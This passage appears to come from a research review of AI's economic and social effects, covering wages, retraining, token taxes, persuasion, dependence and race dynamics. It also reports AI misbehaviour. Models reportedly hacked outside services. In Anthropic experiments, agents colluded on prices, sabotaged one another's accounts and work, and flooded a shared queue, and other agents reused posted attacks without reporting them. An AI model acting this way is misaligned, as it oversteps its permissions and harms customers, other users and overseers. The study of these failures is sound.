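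Economic models of full automation make these assumptions explicit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys several, including work by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario. Many models rely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace labour with AI when AI becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads employers to raise their use of AI relative to labour by more than 1%. A larger share of their spending then goes to AI, and labour's share of income falls.

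In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), there is a range of elasticities of substitution above 1 in which wages rise but labour's share shrinks, because output grows faster than pay. Wages fall only if substitution is easier still. The paper's estimates fall within that range, but they describe an economy that still needs people for most tasks. Substitution could become much easier as AI improves, so researchers have to keep measuring the elasticity, since a model can show only what follows from a given value.

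Researchers could also test the main disagreement more directly by listing new kinds of jobs as they appear and checking a few years later whether people still do them. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to the jobs AI creates than to those it destroys.

### Whether retraining works

Retraining is the most popular policy for helping workers whom AI displaces. In 2026, the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff reviewed 56 randomised US studies of job training, along with experiments in Europe. According to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, an offer of training raises the chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person. Training 100 people costs about $1.3 million and puts two or three more of them in work,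 though some of the others also earn more. Governments recover over half the money through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall.

Some programmes do much better. They focus on one industry, screen applicants carefully and let employers help decide what to teach. Work Shift, an education and employment newsletter, reports that a few have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because building relationships with employers can take years. Job Corps, a large federal programme for young people, had essentially no effect.

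The review concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. This conclusion is more credible because it comes partly from an AI company, which would benefit from a more optimistic one. The evidence may even overstate how much training would help in such a crisis. Randomised studies compare people offered training with people who were not. If a trained person takes a job that someone else would have had, the result looks like a gain even though total employment has not changed. This problem matters much more when jobs are disappearing than when there are plenty of vacancies.

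Most people in these studies were young or on low incomes and trained for about six months to become, for example, nursing aides or welders. A displaced lawyer or accountant may need years to regain their old income. The main US public programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, formally retrains only a small share of participants. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that many of them return to their old field.

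Work Shift reports that the review also considers Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combines training with income support and relocation grants for people who lose work to foreign trade. A similar program might suit workers who can show that they lost their jobs to AI. But few could show this if employers' stated reasons for layoffs are unreliable, and graduates who were never hired have no layoff notice to present. Support for anyone who is unemployed for a long time would avoid this problem, though it would cost more.

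### What the new research money could find out

In July 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five areas. Each could produce useful evidence, but a trial in one place leaves some questions open:

| Area | A study the fund could support | What the study would leave open |
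|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | Randomly give teams AI systems that workers helped to design, or systems that managers chose alone | Whether firms that keep more staff lose business to rivals |
| Moving between jobs | Rapidly expand good training programmes across one state as a "fire drill" | Whether there would be enough jobs in a real crisis |
| Income support | Pay people enough to live on for several years, without conditions | How prices and wages would change if everyone were paid |
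| Stakes in AI's growth | Give people investment accounts before the gains arrive | What the investments will be worth |
| Public investment | Guarantee jobs in public services to displaced workers | Whether voters would fund the jobs permanently |

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support roughly seven to forty projects of that size. Grants this large suit big trials, which are expensive and rare. The fund is less useful to people with an unusual idea and no institution behind them, because it does not accept personal applications or directly finance anything below $1 million. Anthropic wants grantees to publish findings at important milestones, which should make unfavorable results harder to hide. But a company that sells AI still chooses which questions about AI's harms get funded, so governments should pay for some of this research too.

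### Taxing AI and sharing what it earns

In the example at the start of this section, capital owners gained 31.5 units while workers lost 1.5. If the government taxed a quarter of the owners' gain and gave it to workers, workers would have about 66.4 units, 11% more than before AI. If workers had instead owned a tenth of the capital all along, their combined income from pay and capital would have risen from 64 to 65.65 units. Both calculations assume that output still grows by 30%, although a badly designed tax could slow that growth.

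*Position* proposes a "token tax". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies already charge for them. At a rate of 10%, $1 of tokens would generate 10 cents of tax. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, even if the AI company recorded its profits elsewhere. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify it from outside, they would apply an average rate for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system itself.

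The proposal would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy for their own work. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging investment, but it leaves a large gap. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax, while a law firm that replaced its paralegals with AI would not. The usual argument for a robot tax is that employers should not save tax by replacing people with machines, and this version would barely affect their choice between the two. Taxing business use would close the gap but would also make AI more expensive for firms that use it to help their workers.

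Revenue could also be lower than hoped. If the price of tokens fell by 90% while use grew fivefold, a percentage tax would bring in half as much as before. Companies that ran freely available models on their own computers would have no bill to tax, a problem *Position* leaves for further research.

It is also unclear who would ultimately pay a token tax. An AI company could pass it on to customers through higher prices or absorb it through lower profits. Anthropic acknowledges a lack of evidence on who bears taxes on AI-driven returns in general. Economists could learn something from countries that introduced such taxes at different times or rates. They would learn much less from a small pilot, because customers could buy their tokens elsewhere.

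A tax on profits would take most from the companies that gain most, but they could move those profits abroad. Investment accounts avoid this problem because shareholders can own part of a company wherever it pays tax. The accounts also cost less to set up before share prices reflect the gains, so there is good reason to test them early. But a government must first pay for the shares, and poor countries have the least to spend. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. AI could also return office work to the rich countries that now send it abroad, and workers who lost those jobs would have no vote on how the richer country taxed the AI that replaced them.

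## Studying effects on belief, judgement and dependence

People who keep their jobs and incomes may still come to rely on AI to form beliefs and make decisions. This happens to individuals, but it becomes a societal risk when millions of people consult the same few models. Suppose a million voters each ask a different friend about a ballot measure, and each friend's bias changes the voter's chance of supporting it by two percentage points, up or down at random. The effects almost cancel out. If the voters all ask one chatbot whose bias moves each of them two points in the same direction, the measure gains or loses about 20,000 votes, and no single voter would notice anything odd.

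Researchers study four such effects:

- Persuasion changes what someone thinks about a particular question.
- Emotional dependence means that someone turns to AI for comfort or company and finds it hard to do without.
- Weaker critical thinking makes people worse at judging questions for themselves, whatever they currently believe.
- Uniformity of belief means that people's views and reasons become more alike. It can happen even if each person got good advice.

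### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest study of how chatbots affect people's judgement is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues published in January 2026. Two of the four had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about people losing influence over institutions. *Who's in Charge?* examines whether a conversation with AI could leave one person less in charge of their own life. For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell them that the forest is scrubland, press them to value jobs over wildlife when they don't, or write a public comment that misstates their position.

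These correspond to the study's three forms of "disempowerment potential". The rates come from Anthropic's summary:

| Form | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

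The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. It also looked for conditions that might make harm more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, and about 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment to the AI.

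The researchers compared some of the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "severe" that should have been "moderate" still passes. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly labelled just four in every 10,000 conversations as severe reality distortion, the reported rate would be about double the true one. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" is therefore safer to rely on than the exact figures.

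Even a low rate can affect many people. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a figure the researchers assume for illustration, then:

0.076% × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion

About 300,000 a day would involve a severely vulnerable user. Both numbers depend on Claude's rates holding for other chatbots, and they may not hold. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any form, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could have a much higher rate. The calculation also counts conversations rather than people, and one troubled person may have dozens of conversations.

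A conversation can have the potential to disempower a user without harming them, just as a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions could disempower the patient but usually helps. The researchers therefore looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then said, "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that people had taken actions they regretted or that didn't reflect their values. These figures miss users who were harmed but never came back to mention it. The study also has no comparison group, so a user who left a conversation believing in a conspiracy may have believed in it just as firmly before.

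The evidence of a rise over time comes from a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, even within the riskiest topics. This may be because the people giving ratings changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. The trend justifies continued measurement, but it is not enough to conclude that chatbots became more harmful.

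In the same sample, users approved of the flagged conversations more often than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's moral judgements or scripts, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs. This is a problem for companies that train models on what users like. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict how people would rate an answer, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often such replies appeared.

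### Two results on persuasion

AI can now be more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy, discuss it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rate it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a non-political subject, talking to AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

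AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it can make more claims. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

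Few people will sit through a long argument with a chatbot outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot and divided them into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used a normal chatbot. The third also used a normal chatbot, but had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

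Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point shift was indistinguishable from zero, though a scale combining three questions showed a slight effect. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, and those who did usually saw only a passing mention. People whose earlier conversations had the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but it did not persuade them more.

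Timing explains part of the gap, because persuasion fades and Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect right away, while some covert arguments were weeks old. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But timing doesn't seem to explain everything. Even among Velez and colleagues' participants who had a natural opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

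The two designs apply to different threats in an election:

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the design guarantees | A long persuasive conversation takes place | Users choose what to talk about |
| What it measures | How persuasive AI is once someone is listening | How much a hidden instruction changes views in everyday use |
| What it leaves out | How many voters would take part | A chatbot that argues openly or has special training in persuasion |
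| Closest election threat | A campaign that uses AI to text voters | A company that secretly biases its assistant |

The effect on an election depends on how many voters the AI reaches as well as how far it moves each of them:

overall shift = share of voters reached × average shift per voter

If a campaign got 2% of voters into a long conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the overall shift would be about 0.26 points, or 0.04 if the conversations took place months before the vote and the effect had faded to 1.9 points. A biased chatbot that 30% of voters used, and that moved each of them by 1 point, would cause an overall shift of 0.3 points, about the same as the campaign's conversations before their effect faded. Either would decide only a very close election. These shares of voters are invented, and both experiments measured views on policies, while voters' choices between candidates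 are probably harder to change.

A company that tried this would also risk being caught. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. But a company can influence a campaign without hiding anything. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all parties could buy the same AI, its developer could decide which positions it will argue for. The choice of model may also matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

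Neither design covers voters who ask for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. People who ask such questions are already paying attention and may trust the answer. Such requests made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. However, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that people look for more political information as elections approach. Researchers should also measure how sure voters are, as well as whom they support. The experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI conversations could reduce people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days.

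### Companionship and loneliness

Some of the best evidence on how AI affects people's social lives comes from experiments in which people stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and met more people in person. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after they could use AI again.

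About 84% of the participants had used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. So AI may reduce human contact even among people who never treat it as a friend.

The effect on loneliness was small, and wider well-being did not change. Participants knew how long they had to give up AI, which may have influenced their answers. All of them were willing to give it up for $40 a week, so the study excluded the people most attached to AI. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

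The evidence on AI companions themselves is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on two surveys, about a year apart, of people who use Character.AI, a site for talking to AI characters. Using AI for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. Events during the year could also explain the link, since someone who loses a friend may both feel worse and talk more to a chatbot.

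AI companions are not necessarily addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for three weeks, and the word games were more habit-forming. It also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye. Regulators could act on the audit's finding without waiting to learn whether companions make people lonelier on average. That average may hide large differences between users, since *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes users who found emotional support and a place to practise social situations as well as users who became dependent.

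### Thinking without the AI

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether it weakens their thinking. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier AI users reported less critical thinking. The survey is much weaker evidence, because people who dislike mental effort may use AI more.

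Studies of students are consistent with the clinicians' results. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises large field studies in which AI tended to improve homework but worsen closed-book exam results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had used AI also persisted less with problems. But the harm depends on how the AI helps. In one of the student studies, guardrails that structured how students learned with the AI reversed the harm.

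Calculators raised similar fears. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. This is encouraging for uses of AI in which people still decide what to work out and whether the answer makes sense. But a chatbot can make those decisions too, and a student who lets it do so gets no practice in making them.

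Few of these studies last long enough to show whether a lost skill comes back. Researchers could randomly give people different kinds of AI help for a year, then test them on new problems without it, and again a few months later.

### Whether shared models make people think alike

Computer programs are useful for studying uniformity because researchers can compare how people write them separately from how they solve the problem. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to programming contests from 2019 to 2026. Many of these programs set a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. By May 2026, about 92% of the entries that set a seed used 42, a programmers' joke from a comic novel. The number was already popular, but its share grew much faster after ChatGPT came out.

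The wording of the code also became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems did. Burtch argues that people's work becomes more alike in the parts they leave to AI but not in the parts they specify themselves. By this reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot to polish an argument about a new tax keeps their own argument, but someone who asks it what to think about the tax may get the same argument as everybody else.

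Contestants also benefit from trying something different, whereas voters gain little from having unusual opinions, so the result is only mildly reassuring about politics. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) discusses the fear of "knowledge collapse", in which people meet a shrinking range of ideas because asking a chatbot is easier than searching elsewhere. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) adds that free speech laws would not help, because people could still say anything they liked while drawing on the same limited set of ideas. Both papers offer arguments, and nobody has yet shown that AI is making citizens' views converge.

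Personalised assistants might preserve some variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when they would preserve variety in writing styles. But an assistant that adapts to each user's opinions could also keep that user from meeting other views. Society would then stay diverse while each person read a narrower range. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers could ask people to give reasons for and against a policy before and after months of AI use, then count how many different reasons each person gives and how many the whole group gives.

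### Whether people may reasonably defer

Taking advice from someone who knows more is often sensible, and people may reasonably want to take advice from AI too. *Who's in Charge?* accepts this, noting that satellite navigation has made people worse at steering by the stars without making them less free. It also allows that the high ratings for flagged conversations may reflect a real wish to defer. Anthropic adds that users in these conversations asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them, so they were rarely passive victims.

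Most people also seem to stay in charge of the work they give to AI. Anthropic reports findings from Stanford researchers who studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026. People set the direction in nearly three quarters of the conversations, although more than half involved handing over tasks with serious consequences.

Deferring is reasonable when the adviser is reliable and the user has some way to find out if it is wrong. Someone who follows a bad recipe soon finds out, but a chatbot that calls someone's partner manipulative has only that person's account, and the user may end the relationship without ever learning whether the chatbot was right. User satisfaction is not a good check either, since people who adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. Asking users some months later whether they still stand by the decision would be a better one.

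The objection is also about individuals. Even if asking a chatbot makes sense for each voter, it can give one company influence over millions of them. That is a reason to check what the chatbot tells people rather than to discourage them from asking.

### Remedies in training and in institutions

When training models, developers could give less weight to whether users like an answer at once and more to how users feel about it later, or reward answers that help users work out what they value. Models could also give students hints before answers. Anthropic reports that its newer models flatter users less, but calls this "necessary but not sufficient", because users often ask the AI to decide for them. Its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss someone who becomes dependent over several weeks.

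With these changes, users who want a quick answer may switch to a rival product that gives one, and someone in immediate danger may get questions about their values when they need direct help. Users also rate the flagged conversations highly, so developers may be reluctant to change much about how the model responds in them.

Other remedies don't depend on the developer's goodwill. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes. This would work well against a bias that affects everyone, but less well if the chatbot treated users differently, because a test account has no personal history. Anthropic ran its own tests, using more than 600 prompts about the 2026 midterms to check whether Claude searched the web for current information. Such tests help with accuracy, but a company that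 wanted to influence an election probably wouldn't publish tests that exposed it.

Researchers also need data on how people really use chatbots. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations and publish unwelcome findings. The groups saw only summaries, which protected users but made errors hard to catch, and Anthropic chose the groups. Companies could let an independent body choose instead.

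Schools and hospitals can protect skills without changing the AI models. Closed-book exams give students a reason to learn, and clinicians who regularly read some scans without AI would stay in practice. Hospitals could also use the results of those readings to check whether clinicians were getting worse, while there were still experienced colleagues to retrain them.

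## Studying races and failures that spread

A hospital whose doctors can still read scans without AI will cope better if its own AI system fails. But the hospital can't stop developers from cutting tests to beat a rival, or block a fault that starts in a supplier's software or the power grid. No single developer can remove these dangers either, because both depend on what others do.

### The race game

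Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to test their next model fully or rush it out. The invented scores below cover everything each company cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster. Company A's score comes first.

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is cautious, A scores 8 by rushing and 6 by being cautious. If B rushes, A scores 3 by rushing and 1 by being cautious. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and score 3, when they could each have scored 6 by both being cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

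A penalty solves the problem if it costs a company more, on average, than the 2 it gains by rushing. The fine therefore has to be more than 4 if inspectors catch half of all rushed releases, and more than 20 if they catch a tenth.

Repeated dealings can work without a regulator. Suppose each company stays cautious until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. Rushing first gains 2 points once and loses 3 points in each round after that. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, caution pays when:

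3*p* / (1 − *p*) > 2, or *p* > 0.4

If a company takes one extra round to notice that its rival has rushed, *p* has to be above about 0.63. Verification helps because it shortens the time in which a company can benefit from rushing unnoticed. In a one-time race, verification alone would change nothing, since A would rush even if it knew exactly what B was doing. Repetition also stops discouraging rushing if one company expects a lead so large that no later round will matter.

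Changing one score can change the kind of problem. If rushing past a cautious rival earned 5 instead of 8, each company would rush only if it expected the other to. Reassurance might then be enough without fines. So the choice of remedy depends on whether real developers want to get ahead or mainly fear falling behind.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the dilemma to states. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how strongly the two compete. A state that gives up 10 units of capability alone loses 10 units of security. If both give up 10, each loses 10 − 10ψ, which is nothing when ψ is 1. A treaty that limits both states could therefore leave each almost as secure as before. The paper concludes that without cooperation, states will reduce alignment work to the minimum. But its formula omits the damage a misaligned system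 could do to its owner, and a government that feared such damage would have some reason to slow down alone.

### How people play it

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more in each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

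The payoffs tempt players to be unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players would expect 59 points each if both were always safe and about 7 if both were always unsafe. But a player who was unsafe for just one round against an always-safe opponent would win the whole prize at little risk, for an expected 99 points.

People often chose unsafe development even at the highest risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, so neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

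In the experiment, players who took risks endangered only their own winnings. An AI accident could harm millions of people outside the company that caused it, so a company may have even less reason to be careful than the players did. But companies, unlike the players, have regulators to worry about and employees who might resign.

### What companies have done

Anthropic's safety policy originally included a promise to pause developing and deploying models if the company could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)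 calls this a collective action problem and makes some commitments conditional on other developers doing the same.

The decision fits the game well, but besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed tests that could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. The company had introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months of its release, so competitors sometimes copy each other's safety measures too.

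Companies then began to slow down without a binding agreement, which neither player would do in the simple game. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in November it had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

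These slowdowns were limited. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the company had not paused all research, training or products. The companies may have feared their own models, expected rivals to follow, or wanted to prevent regulation. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. Researchers could learn more by checking whether companies keep to a delay after a competitor releases a better model.

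Some of the conditions for cooperation now exist. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and laptops.

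In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety rules. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would want such rules, but so would a large company hoping to burden smaller rivals. Governments can act quickly. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the White House shut down two Claude models in June by imposing export controls on a Friday evening.

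OpenAI and Anthropic still lack a shared definition of going too fast. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they disagree about the unit of measurement and when to slow down. Neither can respond to a breach until they agree on what counts as one. A deal between the two would also leave out other developers, including those in China.

### How one failure becomes many

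Connected systems can fail together even when nobody is racing. Suppose ten regional grid operators use AI to plan for storms, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging a particular kind of storm. Neighbours can lend enough power to cover two failures, but not three. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more failures is about 1.2%. If all ten operators use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 5%, and when they fail, all ten regions fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so checking each operator separately would not reveal the difference.

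In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1%. Trading agents react by selling, which lowers it by another 0.9%, and that fall sets off sales that lower it by 0.81%. If every fall causes another that is *r* times as large, then:

total fall = first fall / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the price falls by 2% in total, and with *r* at 0.9 it falls by 10%. If *r* reaches 1, selling continues until buyers step in or someone halts trading. Agents built on the same model can raise *r*, because they may all sell at the same moment and leave nobody to buy. Financial instability can therefore arise even when each agent follows a sensible rule. Real prices also depend on how much cash buyers have, so researchers would need trading records to estimate *r*.

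Critical overreliance makes recovery slower. A control room might have to make 200 decisions an hour. If its AI can make 250 an hour but its staff, who seldom practise, can make only 40, a six-hour outage leaves a backlog of 960 decisions. Once the AI is working again, it can clear only 50 of these an hour while keeping up with new ones, so catching up takes about another 19 hours. Other services waiting for those decisions may fail in the meantime. AISI also worries about operators who act on a wrong output while the system appears to be working. In that case, there may be no alarm to prompt them to switch to manual control.

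### Experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that copies of a model behave alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other, which lowered everyone's score.

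Similar behaviour can also overload a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Better coordination among agents can harm everyone else. When Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each agent was trying to maximise its own profit, as instructed, but customers lost the benefit of competition.

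In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The agents assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote software that repeatedly killed the others' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The sabotage is partly an alignment failure, since no user asked for it, but the conflict came from instructions that were each reasonable on their own.

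Groups of agents may also be worse than one agent at using what they know. When Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A bank that replaced a committee with four copies of a model might therefore make worse decisions than it would with one copy.

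Anthropic tested only its own models in these experiments, and it expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different information and developers. But real incidents support part of the concern. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used attack methods other agents had posted on a message board. The foundation knew of no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the attack.

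A good next study would test the systems that several banks actually use, including their instructions and data, on the same rare market shock and count how often the systems make the same mistake. If their errors coincided no more often than chance would predict, a shared model would be less worrying than these experiments suggest.

### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organisations had technical failures within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report what happened and what each organisation said about it:

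| Date | Failure | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | US flights, grounded for over four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures | A system outage |
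| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott sign-ins | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The companies also reported no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage did not come from "AI / agents". In a separate incident, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system.

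AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. It had helped find security flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, including some at the NSA. If so, AI and the hurried patching both contributed to the outage. The flaws already existed, and leaving them open might have led to something worse.

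Whether seven failures in a week suggest a pattern depends on how common such failures are. If they happen independently and average one a week, the chance that a year includes a calendar week with at least seven is about 0.4%. If they average two a week, the chance is about 21%. The count is also unreliable, because reporters might not have mentioned Marriott's sign-in problem in a quieter week.

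Investigators would need different evidence for each way AI could have contributed:

- Direct cause. Change records show that an AI agent wrote or approved the faulty update, and the fault disappears when engineers reverse it.
- Shared cause. Two or more of the failed systems relied on the same model, supplier or piece of code, and it failed in each at about the same time.
- Indirect cause. Organisations that rushed to fix flaws found by AI had more outages than similar organisations that did not need those fixes.

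Most of this evidence is in records that only the organisations hold. Their denials are informative, particularly Microsoft's specific one, but a statement of "no evidence of a link" a few days after an outage is weaker evidence than an investigation that looked for a link and found none.

### Conflict between states

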